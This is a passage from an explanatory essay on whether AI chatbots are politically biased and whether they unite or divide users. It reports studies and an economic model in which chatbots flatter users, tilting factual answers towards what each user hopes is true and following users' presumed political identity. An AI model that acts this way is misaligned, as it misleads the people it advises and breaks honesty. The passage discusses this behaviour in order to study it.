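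xAI's system prompts for Grok also contain guidance on approaching political topics neutrally. Hall, who describes a prototype in *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, combined it with OpenAI's and Anthropic's guidance to produce neutral answers from Gemini. Stated aims are not the same as behaviour, though. A Washington Post analysis found that ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments while Gemini offered both sides, according to Hindi (2026), in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*. That may be the same test that limited answers to 30 words.

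OpenAI lets users adjust ChatGPT's tone and give it standing instructions, so a user who wants an opponent could tell it to argue against their politics. Hall points out that American federal guidance on "woke" AI also permits partisan answers when the user has prompted them. Hall proposes that chatbots openly offer a menu of political perspectives, because a model that infers what users want without telling them will drift towards agreement. But Hall concedes that people may rarely use such a menu, and those who do could always pick their own side.

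### Giving both sides is not arguing against the user

A chatbot that argues against each user's politics would give a supporter of waiting periods only the reasons against them, so it is balanced only across all its users. An even-handed chatbot would give her the reasons on both sides. This makes it fair within a single conversation, which is what Anthropic seems to mean by not steering people.

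An even-handed chatbot should also have a different effect from one that argues against the user. If people on both sides move in an argument's direction by similar amounts, equally strong reasons for each side cancel out. An even-handed chatbot would then move the user towards the middle only if she already knew the case for her own side, so that the opposing reasons were newer to her.

People may accept an even-handed chatbot more readily, even if it persuades them less. When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had Americans judge political answers, Democrats preferred left-leaning answers to right-leaning ones and Republicans the reverse, but Hall notes that both liked neutral answers most. This differs from the result for personal advice, where most people chose an affirming chatbot over a neutral one. Politics may be different, or people may approve of neutrality when they rate answers for a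 survey but not look for it when they want support. Hall leans towards the second explanation.

### When political advice from AI unites or divides people

The economists Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, doubt that echo chambers are the main danger. They base their argument on a mathematical model of an AI that advises one person. The model assumes that the AI has better information than the person about some fact that matters to them, that its objective includes both accuracy and how well off the person feels, and that what a person believes can differ from what they would like to believe.

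Such an AI tilts its advice towards what the user would like to be true. Suppose two users both rate the evidence that waiting periods save lives at 5 out of 10, which is correct. One hopes they work and the other hopes they don't, so the AI tells the first 7 and the second 3. Users who take these answers at face value end up 4 points apart, despite starting with the same belief. More sophisticated users know the AI flatters them and correct for the 2 points. Even they learn less than they could, because the answers of an AI that accommodates its user also vary less with the facts.

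The tilt is smaller for people who are well informed, and for people who already believe what they want to be true. For example, a committed opponent of gun laws who wants waiting periods to fail, and is sure that they do, would get fairly informative advice. In *Will Talking Politics with AI Unite or Divide Us?* (2026), Egorov says "the real problem" is people whose beliefs and wishes conflict, especially when they are unsure of the truth. He thinks they are probably also the most likely to ask an AI. On this account, AI can bring people closer to the facts, and so to each other, when they are informed or know how to discount flattery.

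The preference evidence supports the assumption about naive users fairly well. Rathje and colleagues' participants thought the agreeing chatbots were unbiased, so they probably did not correct for flattery. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest why an AI might come to give weight to users' feelings, since people go back to one that agrees with them. But a default chatbot did not make Rathje and colleagues' participants more extreme, so that weight may be small in ordinary products, or the companies' instructions may limit its effect.

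The claim about torn users is harder to test. Agreeing chatbots made people with existing opinions more extreme, but those chatbots had been told to agree. Egorov and Sonin's AI decides for itself how far to accommodate someone. Fu and colleagues' audit comes closer to that. When a conservative user stated a left-leaning opinion, two models followed the user's identity rather than the opinion, as if they were serving the user's presumed wishes. But a party label is only a rough guide to what someone hopes is true, and the audit's dilemmas had no correct answer. Egorov and Sonin suggest varying people's stated preferences and prior beliefs independently, which would show how far an AI's answers still depend on the facts.

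The larger difficulty for their conclusion is that people can choose which chatbot they use. They explain how an AI treats the person it is advising, but the committed opponent of gun laws does not have to keep using one that gives him informative advice. If it contradicts him, he is likely to find it less credible and switch to a chatbot that agrees with him, which recreates the echo chamber. The torn user may be more willing to listen. In the studies of conversations with ChatGPT, people who scored higher on intellectual humility were more open to information whether or not it supported their views. If people choose their own chatbots, one that argues against their views might therefore mostly help those who already have doubts, and seldom reach committed partisans on either side.
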